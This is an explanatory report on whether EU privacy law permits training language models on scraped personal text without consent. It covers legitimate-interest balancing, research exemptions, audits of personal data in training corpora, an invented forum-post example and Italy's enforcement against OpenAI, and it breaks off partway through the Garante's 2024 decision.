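# Training AI models on personal text without consent: legitimate interest, research exemptions and safeguards

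## How personal text enters training data and which rules apply to it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by processing enormous amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes. Much of that text contains information about people, including their names, addresses, opinions, illnesses and old disputes on forums. Developers rarely ask those people for consent. European privacy law requires a justification for every use of information about an identifiable person, and developers there have mostly argued that their legitimate interest in training outweighs the effect on those people. Some argue instead that training is scientific research, for which the law relaxes several of its rules. Regulators and courts have been testing both arguments since 2023 and disagree with each other.

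### How a model takes in text

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives a passage and predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a much smaller, selected set of material, such as sample answers to imitate, judgements about which of two answers is better, or tasks on which the model's attempts are scored.

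Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. The American non-profit AI2 publishes the training data for its model Olmo 3. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text (about 23.7 terabytes) for the smaller version, compared with 45 billion tokens for all of post-training. Nearly all the strangers who appear in a model's training data therefore enter it during pretraining.

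Most of that text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies billions of web pages into a public archive. Developers add code repositories and digitised books, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes. No one reads the text; software cleans it, partly to reduce private, harmful or copyrighted content. FineWeb2, a widely used collection, applies a single automated recipe to Common Crawl to produce text in more than a thousand languages. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an AI agent searched the Slovak part, which has 26.5 million documents, and found that the recipe's filters had missed a content farm that made up 5.32% of that part. Filters that miss junk on that scale are unlikely to catch a single sentence about a person.

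Some developers also pay publishers or platforms for archives. Such a licence settles copyright and access, but not the rights of the people named in the articles. Companies that run social networks or chatbots can use their own users' posts and conversations. They have an account and an email address through which to contact each user, but no such details for the friends and relatives those users mention.

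Institutional records are another source. About half a million work emails from the American energy company Enron became public after its collapse and were included in the Pile, an open training collection from 2020. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear both in the original emails and in the Pile's copy.

### How much personal data the collections hold

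Outsiders cannot tell how personal text entered the training data of most commercial models, because developers seldom publish that data. Even those who release a model's parameters for download usually keep the text private. Researchers have to audit open collections and draw inferences about the unpublished data.

In the most thorough audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. They downloaded a random 0.1%, or 12.8 million items, extracted the writing inside the images, and ran a tool that flags personal details such as names and identity numbers. The tool makes many mistakes, so they checked flagged items by hand before counting them. The confirmed items included credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, social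 security numbers and children's birth certificates. One image shows a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and the caption gives the child's full name and medical condition.

The researchers searched for CVs by keyword and found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found a matching person online, usually on LinkedIn, with at least three details in common. Scaled up to the full dataset, this gives an estimated 136,000 to 200,000 CVs of traceable people. Some CVs disclosed disability, religion, criminal record or the birth dates of children.

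The makers of CommonPool tried to protect people by blurring faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector over 100,000 images and found 854 that contained faces although the original software had detected none, which implies at least 100 million such images in the full dataset. Many of those faces are tiny, so the figure overstates how many people a viewer could recognise. The other counts are more likely too low, because English keyword searches miss a great deal.

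CommonPool is used to train image models, so its numbers do not carry over to language models, but the text collections draw on the same crawl. In the best recent audit of text, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched all 383 billion tokens of the Pile for patterns that look like email addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and North American phone numbers. They then checked a sample by hand to estimate how often each kind of match was real, and corrected the totals accordingly. They expect only some 278,000 of the roughly 1.28 million apparent phone numbers to be genuine, because part numbers and programming constants look much the same. They also expect 12.6 million genuine email addresses, or roughly one in every 30,000 tokens, and 4.4 million genuine IP addresses.

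These counts cover strings with a recognisable format. Sentences that link a name to a diagnosis have no such format, yet they can do a person the most harm. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) reports a search for such disclosures in 2.61 million Japanese texts from Common Crawl. Software found personal names in 1.06 million of them. Two small language models then looked for texts that seemed to disclose something sensitive about an identifiable person, and they agreed on 2,373. A larger model reviewed these and kept 1,216, including 377 about medical history and 316 about disability.

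The rate of one text in about 2,100 is probably too low, because the researchers designed the procedure to collect clean examples and discarded most candidates. One of the small models flagged 72,262 texts on its own, and 11% of a hand-checked sample of 100 were correct. If that share holds, the true number is closer to 8,000, or one text in 330, though the small sample makes this a rough estimate. The full Japanese collection has 184 million texts, so even at one in 2,100 it would contain more than 80,000 sensitive disclosures.

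### Why developers do not ask for consent

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national privacy regulators agree on common guidance, adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* in July 2026 as a draft for public comment. The draft gives the usual explanation of why consent will most probably not be available to a company that scrapes web pages, or copies them in bulk by automated means. In the EDPB's view, the company has no relationship with the people on those pages and most probably cannot identify each of them, let alone get an answer from each before the copying starts.

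Consent can be difficult to obtain, but how difficult depends on how the developer chooses to collect the data. The EDPB describes a developer that takes posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, written within the last two years, with names and email addresses attached. It concludes that the developer should inform each of them individually. A developer that can do this can also ask them for consent. Consent becomes impracticable when the developer decides to collect a large part of the internet without knowing what is there.

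A harder problem, which a smaller crawl would not solve, is that the person who uploads a text is often not the person it describes. Asking every forum user for permission would still leave out the sister, patient or ex-husband mentioned in a post. Some privacy scholars, whose work Hong and colleagues review, also doubt that consent protects people much even where companies ask for it, because nobody can read and judge all the resulting notices.

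Consent under European law has to be informed and can be withdrawn, so people learn how their data will be used, choose whether to allow it, and can change their minds. Without it, a person has to discover the use and work out who is responsible before objecting, which can be dispiriting. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an older image collection, and wanted them removed. One of its makers replied that the hosting website was responsible because the collection held only links. The EDPB adds that people who never complain can also be affected, because they may stop writing things they suspect a model might take in or trace back to them.

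### The basic rules

The main privacy law in the EU is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, and the UK has its own version. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Information can be personal data without including a name if other details point to one individual. The GDPR still applies to information that has been published, whereas California's privacy act exempts much of what people have made public.

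The data subject is the person the data describe. The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and is responsible for that use. If a developer hires a firm to scrape to its instructions, the developer is generally the controller and the firm works on its behalf. If the developer uses a dataset that someone else has already scraped, each is normally responsible for its own part, according to the EDPB. A developer that trains on Common Crawl therefore remains responsible for its own use of the data.

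Every use of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR:

- the person's consent;
- a contract with the person that makes the use necessary;
- a legal obligation on the controller;
- the protection of somebody's life;
- a task in the public interest or under official authority;
- a legitimate interest of the controller or of someone else.

Private developers nearly always rely on legitimate interest. They must have a real and lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and pass a balancing test showing that the data subject's interests do not outweigh it.

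Article 9 forbids the use of special categories of data, such as data on health, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Another covers data that the person has manifestly made public, but not what other people have published about them. A controller using sensitive data needs both an Article 9 exception and a legal basis under Article 6.

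### What changes when the purpose is research

The GDPR treats scientific research generously, but the provisions are scattered. The table covers those that matter most for training.

| GDPR article | The ordinary rule | What research use changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(b) | Controllers may not reuse data in ways incompatible with the original purpose | Reuse for research counts as compatible |
| 5(1)(e) | Controllers may keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose requires | They may keep data longer if they use them only for research |
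| 9(2)(j) | Controllers may not use special categories of data | They may, if the research needs the data and EU or national law provides for it |
| 14(5)(b) | Controllers must inform people whose data they obtained elsewhere | They may skip individual notice if it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research |
| 17(3)(d) | People can have their data erased in certain cases | The controller may refuse if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it |
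| 21(6) | People can object to the use of their data | They still can, but the controller may refuse if a public-interest task requires the use |
| 89 | | Controllers must adopt safeguards, such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes); EU or national law may limit further rights |

Controllers outside research can also rely on Article 14(5)(b), although the EDPB warns them against doing so routinely. The UK has since reworded Article 5(1)(b) in its version of the GDPR.

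Research is not one of the six legal bases in Article 6, and none of the provisions in the table makes it one. Each provision removes or relaxes a particular duty, but the controller still needs a legal basis under Article 6. This is the point people most often miss, usually because "compatible with the original purpose" in Article 5(1)(b) sounds like permission. The law firm DLA Piper's *EDPB guidelines on scientific research* (2026) calls compatibility and lawfulness "distinct and cumulative requirements".

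The EDPB factsheet *Scientific research* (2026) gives an example close to model training. A private institute has lawfully collected social media posts to study a dialect, and later wants to use them for research on an app that helps people spell it. The institute does not have to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, but it must still identify a legal basis, for instance legitimate interest, and put safeguards in place. So a developer that proves its training is research has fewer other duties, but must still meet the balancing test if it relies on legitimate interest. Whether commercial training counts as research is a separate dispute.

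### One forum post, from web page to model

In an invented example, a member of a small-town choir writes on its public forum in 2019: "Tomas Berg won't be singing with us this spring. He has just found out he has multiple sclerosis." The post is personal data because it names Berg and links him to one town through the choir. It is also health data, which is a special category. Berg did not write the post and may not know that it exists.

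The GDPR applies as soon as a crawler copies the page, because collecting personal data already counts as processing it. Whoever decided on the crawl therefore needs a legal basis. The choir never set up a robots.txt file, the standard way for a site to tell crawlers to keep out, but in the EDPB's view this does not mean anyone has consented. A developer that later downloads the crawl archive also becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis.

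Article 9 is the more serious obstacle. Berg has not given explicit consent or made his illness public himself. If the developer is doing scientific research, Article 9(2)(j) may help, provided that a suitable EU or national law exists. Otherwise, the developer may have a narrow argument based on a 2019 judgment of the EU's top court on search engines, which applied the ban on processing sensitive data to an operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning can sometimes extend to sensitive data that a scraper picks up by accident, despite real efforts to avoid them, such as excluding websites that typically hold such data. A patients' forum is an obvious site to exclude, but few developers would think to exclude a choir's website.

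Under Article 14, the developer must also inform Berg that it is processing his data, unless it can invoke Article 14(5)(b) and publish a general notice on its website instead. The EDPB accepts such a notice for a developer that gathers twenty years of forum posts without direct identifiers and leaves out pages on which people are directly identifiable. Berg's page has his full name on it, so the example does not cover him. A developer with billions of pages would probably still argue that finding him takes disproportionate effort, and Berg would have to come across the notice himself.

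The next step is cleaning, where the duty of data minimisation allows controllers to use only the personal data they need. The EDPB recommends filters that recognise data by their format. These would delete a phone number below the post but leave the two sentences about Berg. A classifier of the kind that Minamoto and colleagues built might flag those sentences, and the developer should then delete them at once. Replacing his name with a placeholder would not fully protect him, because people in the town could still work out who had left the choir that spring. The principle of accuracy also applies, since the diagnosis may have turned out to be wrong and the archived copy would not show this.

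If the post survives the filters, it goes into pretraining. It was written to tell a choir about an absence, but it is now used to build a commercial product or, if the developer can show this, for research. If the new purpose is research, Article 5(1)(b) settles whether it is compatible with the original one; otherwise, that question remains open. In training, the post is a few dozen tokens, each of which shifts the model's parameters very slightly. Whether the model could later reproduce the sentence depends on memorisation, a model's tendency to retain particular passages.

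Years later Berg finds the old thread and writes to the developer. He can ask for erasure under Article 17 and object under Article 21, though a developer doing research may be able to refuse on the grounds in the table. Under Article 11, a developer that cannot identify the people in its data does not have to go looking for them, but this exemption ends once Berg supplies enough detail to find his entry, and he can quote the exact sentence. Deleting it from the stored dataset is then simple. However, the EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. For sensitive data, it expects them to filter the model's output instead and to keep checking for anything the filter misses.

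## The European test for scraping personal text without consent

Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* describes consent as "effectively off the table" for scraping at scale. A private developer in Europe therefore has to show that its legitimate interest outweighs the effect on the people in the text. Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB how developers should prove this, since the national authorities had no common answer, and the EDPB responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 apply the same test to web scraping for generative AI and add worked examples.

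The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. The EDPB has published only the July version so far, and it can next adopt a final text at the plenary meeting scheduled for 15 and 16 December. Neither document binds a court, but national authorities wrote both together and are likely to follow them when they investigate a developer.

The test has three steps, and a developer that fails any of them cannot rely on legitimate interest.

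### A lawful, precise and real interest

The interest is the benefit a controller hopes to gain, while the purpose is the specific thing it does with the data. For example, a company might have an interest in offering customers a chatbot and use forum posts for the purpose of training it. The EDPB accepts an interest as legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Its examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users and building a system that detects fraud.

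A commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to the law, according to *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, guidance that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published in English in January 2026. The guidance cites a 2024 judgment of the EU Court of Justice for this point. According to the CNIL, an interest is not legitimate if the planned system has no connection to the organisation's activities or if nobody could legally deploy it.

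Developers of general-purpose models find it harder to be precise, because they do not know what people will use the models for. The EDPB recommends that they describe the objective of the development, for instance whether it is commercial or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. One sentence in a privacy policy could do that, so few developers will fail at this step. But in the later balancing test, the CNIL gives less weight to an interest as broad as "providing new services to its users".

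### Whether less personal data would do

At the necessity step, a regulator checks whether using the data will achieve the aim and whether a less intrusive method would achieve it too. If a developer could reach the same goal with a model trained without personal data, the EDPB considers using personal data unnecessary.

A lot depends on how good the alternative has to be. In the draft, the EDPB looks for a method that is "equally effective" and less intrusive. This favours developers, because a model usually loses some knowledge when text is removed from its training data. In a footnote to the Opinion, however, the EDPB quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice who thought, in an older case on a German register of foreign residents, that for an alternative "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". If a model trained on heavily filtered text knew less about obscure people but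 was otherwise as good, it would probably count as an alternative under the adviser's standard and not under the stricter one. The EDPB does not reconcile the two standards.

In its draft, the EDPB states that data minimisation permits training on large volumes of data, provided the developer leaves out personal data it does not need. It wants the developer to assess what it needs before scraping starts, and suggests narrower collection criteria, pseudonymised data or synthetic (software-generated) text. The CNIL recommends synthetic data where it does not harm the model's performance, but warns that such data are not always anonymous. It also expects developers to keep up with methods that need less personal data, so a collection that is necessary now may not be a few years later.

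The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in the training text with fake ones, and says this may work particularly well for language models because the content of the data may not matter. Yet it treats the replacement as an optional safeguard in the balancing test. If fake names are good enough for training, the real names of private people were never necessary, and the developer should fail at the second step, necessity, whatever safeguards it offers in the balancing test.

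Developers have a decent case for keeping some names in training data. A useful model has to be able to identify who led a country or discovered a drug, and name-replacement software cannot reliably tell public figures from private individuals. This does not justify keeping every name, and a developer that has never tried to separate the two groups will struggle to prove that it could not.

### What goes into the balance

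In the last step, the regulator weighs the developer's interest against the effects on the people in the data. The EDPB includes their interest in controlling their own information, and it considers the nature of the data, how the controller uses them and the likely consequences. Financial and location data weigh heavily even though they fall outside the special categories, and so do data about children. Scraping itself also weighs against the developer because it collects large amounts of data from many people indiscriminately.

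Some of the risks come from the finished model. The EDPB worries that someone could use a model to identify people who wrote anonymously, especially if the model can search the web. Because the EDPB considers how likely such consequences are, a developer can improve its position by making them less likely.

Benefits count as well, including benefits to strangers. The CNIL gives the example of a speech recognition system that helps people with disabilities fill in official forms, and it accepts that releasing a model openly can help research if the developer adds sufficient safeguards. Weighing benefits is awkward for general-purpose models because their developers can claim almost any benefit, from medicine to schoolwork, while the burden falls on people who may never use the product.

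What people could reasonably expect at the time and in the context of collection also matters a great deal, according to the GDPR's preamble. The EDPB treats a notice in a privacy policy as only one piece of evidence about those expectations. It also considers whether people know that their data are online at all. In the Opinion, it cites a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice doubted that Meta's wish to improve its products could override its users' interests, given the scale of the processing and the fact that users could not expect it.

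In the draft, the EDPB accepts that people may by now be aware that others collect and reuse what they post, but adds that nobody can expect this in every situation and for every kind of data. As a rule of thumb, people who have made their data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to use it. This reasoning is partly circular. People have learned to expect scraping because companies have been doing it for years without asking, so counting that awareness in the companies' favour rewards them for the practice.

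### The weight of robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and login walls

Website operators can signal in several ways that they do not want automated visitors. A robots.txt file tells crawlers which pages they may visit, and an ai.txt file sets similar rules for AI uses, but neither can stop a crawler that ignores it. A CAPTCHA sets a task that only a human is supposed to be able to complete, and a login wall hides pages from anyone without an account.

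In the Opinion, the EDPB listed these signals among possible mitigating measures and said that respecting robots.txt "may prove useful". In the draft, it has moved them to the section on data minimisation, which is a duty for every controller, and states that a developer should exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through such technical measures. A developer cannot count something the law already requires as an extra safeguard, so obeying robots.txt would become the minimum and would not count in the developer's favour in the balancing test.

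The signals also affect what users can reasonably expect, as the EDPB illustrates with two examples of people uploading data to a content-sharing platform. In Example 4, the platform is freely accessible, does not prohibit scraping and tells users that others may scrape their content, so they can reasonably expect companies to train AI on it. In Example 5, users cannot reasonably expect such training because the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and expressly states that it does not allow the use of their data for developing AI models.

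However, the platform in the first example has warned its users, and the one in the second has promised to protect them. Most websites do neither. The EDPB writes that people are less likely to expect scraping if they are aware that a site has measures against it, but hardly anyone who posts on a hobby forum has read its robots.txt file. The two examples give no clear answer on whether users should expect scraping on an ordinary forum that has a robots.txt file but has made no promise to its members.

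The CNIL takes a firmer view than the EDPB. It considers that the processing cannot fall within people's reasonable expectations if the developer fails to exclude sites that explicitly object through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs. This test does not depend on whether users knew about the robots.txt file, so it is easier to apply and closes the gap between the EDPB's two examples.

In Example 4, the EDPB decides only what people can expect and leaves the rest of the balancing test open. Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* reads the example too generously, summarising it as "Measures absent - scraping for AI allowed". Zyte is a scraping company and has an interest in that reading. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, says that if platforms use such measures and make clear that they oppose AI training, third parties "cannot simply point to public accessibility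 of content" as a justification.

As a mitigating measure, the EDPB suggests leaving out data that only logged-in users can see. It suggests the same for open pages that people would not expect to be public, such as an online directory in which anyone can look up a name and address. According to Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France*, the CNIL sanctioned Kaspr for building a database that included the contact details of LinkedIn users who had limited their visibility.

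The website operator controls all these signals and may have priorities other than the people on its pages. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* suggests that organisations hosting personal data may want to revisit their own use of such features. A platform can block every other developer and still train on its users' posts itself. Someone whose ex-colleague writes about them on a site without a robots.txt file cannot send a signal of their own.

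### When safeguards can tip the balance

If the balance goes against a developer, it can add mitigating measures and try again. These have to go beyond what the GDPR already demands. The EDPB suggests, among other things:

- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights;
- letting people opt out without giving a reason;
- erasing data on request even when Article 17 does not require it;
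- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data, together with how they got it to do so.

The draft adds a public, updated list of the websites a developer has scraped. It also does not clearly separate measures the law already requires from additional safeguards. The EDPB describes excluding intrusive websites both as important for complying with data minimisation and as a measure that reduces the impact, so a developer might claim credit for something it already had to do.

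Examples 6 and 7 show how much safeguards can matter. In Example 6, an organisation collects voice recordings from the internet to market a voice generator and does nothing to protect the recordings or prevent malicious reuse. It cannot rely on legitimate interest. In Example 7, an organisation builds a text generator using only freely accessible sources. It limits memorisation, restricts harmful output, names its sources, leaves out copyrighted works whose owners have objected to data mining, and helps people exercise their rights where it can identify them. In this case, the EDPB considers that the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

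The EDPB's one example for text that passes the test also requires the developer to use only content that the data subjects have manifestly made public themselves. No general web crawl meets this condition, because people constantly write about other people. The developer would have to exclude news reports, obituaries, reviews and forum threads, or check who wrote each sentence about whom. The example therefore describes a model that few companies build. It appears almost word for word in the CNIL guidance from six months earlier.

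In the CNIL's other examples, a social network may generally train a search assistant on its forum posts if it leaves out private messages and account information and offers an opt-out in advance, linked from its homepage. A coaching platform needs its clients' consent to train a chatbot on their conversations, because clients expect confidentiality. The developer of an image generator is unlikely to pass the test if it scrapes indiscriminately, does not exclude pornographic sites and gives its purpose as "the provision of new services".

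### Sensitive data that a crawler picks up by accident

Processing special categories of data requires an exception under Article 9, and a bulk crawler rarely has one. Because a large crawl always collects some sensitive text, a literal reading of Article 9 would make almost any such crawl unlawful.

The EDPB looks for a solution in *GC and Others* (C-136/17), the Court of Justice's 2019 judgment on search engines. The Court refused to exempt search engines from Article 9, but held that the ban applies to an operator only because of the links it shows in searches for a person's name, and through a check the operator makes when that person complains. A search engine therefore does not have to vet the whole web in advance.

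In the EDPB's view the judgment can also cover AI training, if four conditions hold:

- the processing has relevant similarities to a search engine's;
- the developer collects sensitive data only incidentally and never on purpose;
- it is difficult or impossible to tell whether, and to what extent, the crawl contains such data;
- the developer does what is within its power to keep the data from spreading.

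To meet the last condition, the developer has to filter before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds them, test whether attackers can extract them from the model, filter the output and keep monitoring it. The journalist White reports in *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines* that Gwendal Le Grand, deputy head of the EDPB's secretariat, told an online discussion that incidental collection is "not unlawful" so long as the developer takes steps to stop the data from spreading.

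The comparison with search engines has several weaknesses. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Squire Patton Boggs, identifies the most serious one. A search engine can remove a link for one person, who can then check that it has gone. A developer cannot do the same with a trained model and can only filter its output. The Court could be flexible with search engines because the harm was reversible, but the EDPB has kept that flexibility for AI models, where the harm cannot be reversed. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, because whoever runs a copy can switch the filter off.

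Another weakness is that the EDPB never spells out the similarity condition. A search engine points readers to the original page, while a developer copies the page and uses it to make a different product. Both crawl the web without knowing what they will find, but another condition already covers that.

The word "incidental" also covers too much. A developer that uses a collection like the Japanese one that Minamoto and colleagues audited can be certain it is taking in people's diagnoses, even if it doesn't know whose. The EDPB counts this as incidental because the developer does not intend it and tries to prevent it. It still counts as incidental when a larger crawl brings in more diagnoses.

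Still, a strict reading of Article 9 would also have outlawed search engines, and the Court was unwilling to accept that. EU legislators may settle the matter before the courts do. In October 2026 the member states backed a change to the GDPR that creates "massive loopholes for AI", according to *AI*, by the privacy group noyb.

### The choir post under the three steps

Suppose a company is training a commercial chatbot on a web crawl that includes the invented post about Tomas Berg's multiple sclerosis. The company has a legitimate interest, since the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent as an example of one.

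Whether the processing was necessary depends on whether the regulator examines the post alone or the whole dataset. If it examines the post, the company loses, because a chatbot can learn how people announce an absence from a choir without learning Berg's name. If it examines the dataset, the company can argue that no filter would have found every post of this kind without also removing much of the text it needed. For individual notice under Article 14, the EDPB states that a controller should weigh the dataset as a whole. It does not state this for necessity, where the choice between post and dataset could decide the case.

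In the balancing test, nearly everything about the post favours Berg. It concerns his health, and he did not publish it, so the rule of thumb about people who make their own data visible does not apply to him. In the company's favour, the choir's forum is open and has no robots.txt file. A regulator could infer something from this about what the choir's members might expect, but very little about what Berg might expect. An opt-out list would help him only if he knew about both the post and the company.

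If the choir's webmaster had set up a robots.txt file in 2019 and the company had ignored it, the CNIL would consider the scraping outside people's reasonable expectations, and the EDPB would ask why the company had not excluded the site. Berg's position would then be much stronger, even though the webmaster's decision would have been about web traffic and Berg would have had no part in it.

The company would also have to show that *GC and Others* covers the post, which it probably could if it had filtered seriously and had not sought out health data. If the regulator judged the post on its own, the company would most likely fail at the second or third step. It could win only if its safeguards across the whole dataset made up for what happened to him.

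### Models already trained unlawfully

Many models were on the market before any regulator had applied this test to them. If a developer fails the test, an authority can fine it, restrict the processing for a time, or order it to erase the data it took unlawfully. If that data cannot be separated out, the EDPB accepts that the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate, and the authority can consider whether retraining would solve the problem and what is technically and financially feasible.

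How unlawful training affects later use of a model depends on whether personal data remain in it and who is using it. If personal data remain and the same developer runs the model, the EDPB wants regulators to decide case by case whether training and use are separate activities and how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of the use. A developer that relies on legitimate interest to run the model must take the unlawful training into account in a new balancing test. The unlawful training counts against the developer, since people are unlikely to expect a company to go on using data it should never have collected.

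A bank that builds a customer assistant on another company's model is in a different position from the developer, although the model may contain the same data. The bank has to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model lawfully, including where the data came from, whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The assessment has to be more thorough if the bank's use creates greater risks for the people in the training data. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems declare that their system complies with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive. Filters that the bank cannot remove may count in its favour.

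One finding against a major developer could therefore affect thousands of companies that use its models, because none could plausibly claim ignorance of it. Before such a finding, their duty to check is much lighter. The EDPB does not require an independent audit, and few customers could audit a dataset that the developer keeps secret.

If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then anonymises it, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the earlier breach does not affect later use. The developer must be able to demonstrate that the model is anonymous, not merely assert it. Authorities can still act against the original training, but a company that took people's data unlawfully could go on profiting from the data as long as nobody could extract them from the model.

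National law may also make a difference. The EDPB points to a provision of Italy's data protection code that bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules. When the Opinion appeared, Euronews (2024) reported digital-rights advocate Dominguez de Olazabal's view that leaving authorities so much discretion risks inconsistent enforcement.

### Objections to the draft

The EDPB's draft requires a developer to set precise criteria, map the data and filter out sensitive categories before it collects anything. Developers and their lawyers object that this requires knowledge they cannot have because, as lawyers argue in Privacy World, the contents of an untargeted crawl become known only afterwards. The EDPB partly concedes the point, writing that it is "not obvious" how a controller running such a crawl can demonstrate compliance, but it still requires the controller to do so.

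A developer can exclude patient forums or social networks for minors without knowing every page it scrapes, and a filter for phone numbers works on pages nobody has read. It can also check a sample. Academic teams with far smaller budgets have estimated how many email addresses and medical disclosures large collections contain. A developer cannot guarantee that these measures will catch everything, but the EDPB does not ask for that. In the discussion that White reported, Le Grand conceded that "it's quite difficult to have 100% assurance".

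The lawyers have a better point about copyright. The EDPB's Example 7 includes respect for copyright opt-outs in a privacy test, but data protection authorities lack the evidence, and usually the power, to judge it. For general-purpose models, the AI Act makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising this. The EDPB could reply that the example shows one way to pass and does not make every element compulsory. It would help if the final text made this clear.

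Some privacy advocates think the EDPB excuses too much. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, commented on the draft on 30 October 2026, asking the EDPB to state more firmly when companies cannot legally scrape for AI training, "which is nearly always". The draft gives this view some support. In it, the EDPB accepts that scraping happens without people's knowledge, that they can hardly prevent it, and that nobody can easily delete their data from a model afterwards, but it still allows a developer to make up for all this with safeguards.

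Some of those safeguards do little for the person concerned. The lawyers in Privacy World argue that an output filter does not reduce the interference with people's rights, because the data stay in the model and the filter only hides them. This is slightly overstated, because a filter that works does make it less likely that Berg's neighbours will read about his illness in a chatbot's answer, and likelihood is part of the EDPB's test. But the filter gives him no control over his data, which is the interest the EDPB names first. The lawyers conclude that a developer can in substance comply by keeping a defensible record of its diligence, even if the intrusion is no smaller.

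EPIC also objects that the EDPB's draft does not address organisations that scrape the web and make the results available to others without intending to train AI themselves. EPIC has commercial data brokers in mind, but the description also seems to fit Common Crawl, the source of much of the text in language models. A developer that downloads such an archive can remove websites and filter the rest, but only after the scraping is over. In such cases, the draft makes no one responsible for the precautions that the EDPB wants before collection, which are the only ones that would have kept anyone from obtaining Berg's diagnosis.

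## Italy's fine against OpenAI and its annulment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took action against OpenAI over ChatGPT in March 2023, before the EDPB had explained how the legitimate-interest test applies to AI models. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 without considering whether the company had broken the law.

### The order of March 2023 and the conditions for ChatGPT's return

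On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. The Garante opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press, and soon extended it well beyond the bug. On 30 March it issued an emergency order temporarily restricting OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended access to ChatGPT there, as the trade news site PPC Land (2026) recounts.

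The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later imposed the fine, lists four concerns apart from the bug: OpenAI had not properly informed people about the use of their data, had no legal basis for training, produced false statements about people and did not check its users' ages.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. Several of them concerned training. OpenAI had to:

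- publish a notice about the training, addressed also to people who had never used ChatGPT;
- give those people, as well as users, a way to object;
- correct false information about people, or erase it if correction was technically impossible;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and choose either consent or legitimate interest;
- run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed in advance.

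The first two conditions would have mattered to someone like Tomas Berg, who appears in the training text but has not used the product. OpenAI later confirmed that it had offered no opt-out to non-users until the Garante intervened. According to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025), it also told the Garante that 99% of its pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl.

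On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions and had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis. For the campaign, it arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, bought space in two dailies and offered to make a video with the Garante, but it had not agreed any of this with the regulator beforehand. The Garante objected strongly and thought OpenAI's later proposals were unlikely to reach the public.

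### What the Garante decided in November 2024

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and adopted Decision 755 on 2 November. It divided the €15 million fine, about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, into three parts:

- €9 million for failing to identify a legal basis for training, failing to inform people properly and failing to check ages;
- €5.68 million for not carrying out the campaign as ordered;
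- €320,000 for reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Irish authority and not to the Garante.

More than a third of the total fine was therefore for mishandling a publicity campaign. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell people how ChatGPT uses their data and how to object. Chiara notes that the Garante had never used this power before. OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

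On legal basis, the Garante found only that OpenAI had failed to show that it chose one before it started processing, as the GDPR requires. The Garante held that the GDPR had applied to OpenAI since 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT to the public, including people in the EU. OpenAI's first draft of its legitimate-interest assessment dated from 24 February 2023, almost three months later. Its privacy policy of March 2023 cited legitimate interest for developing its services, but the Garante considered this too late, and too vague for readers to understand that it meant training a language model.

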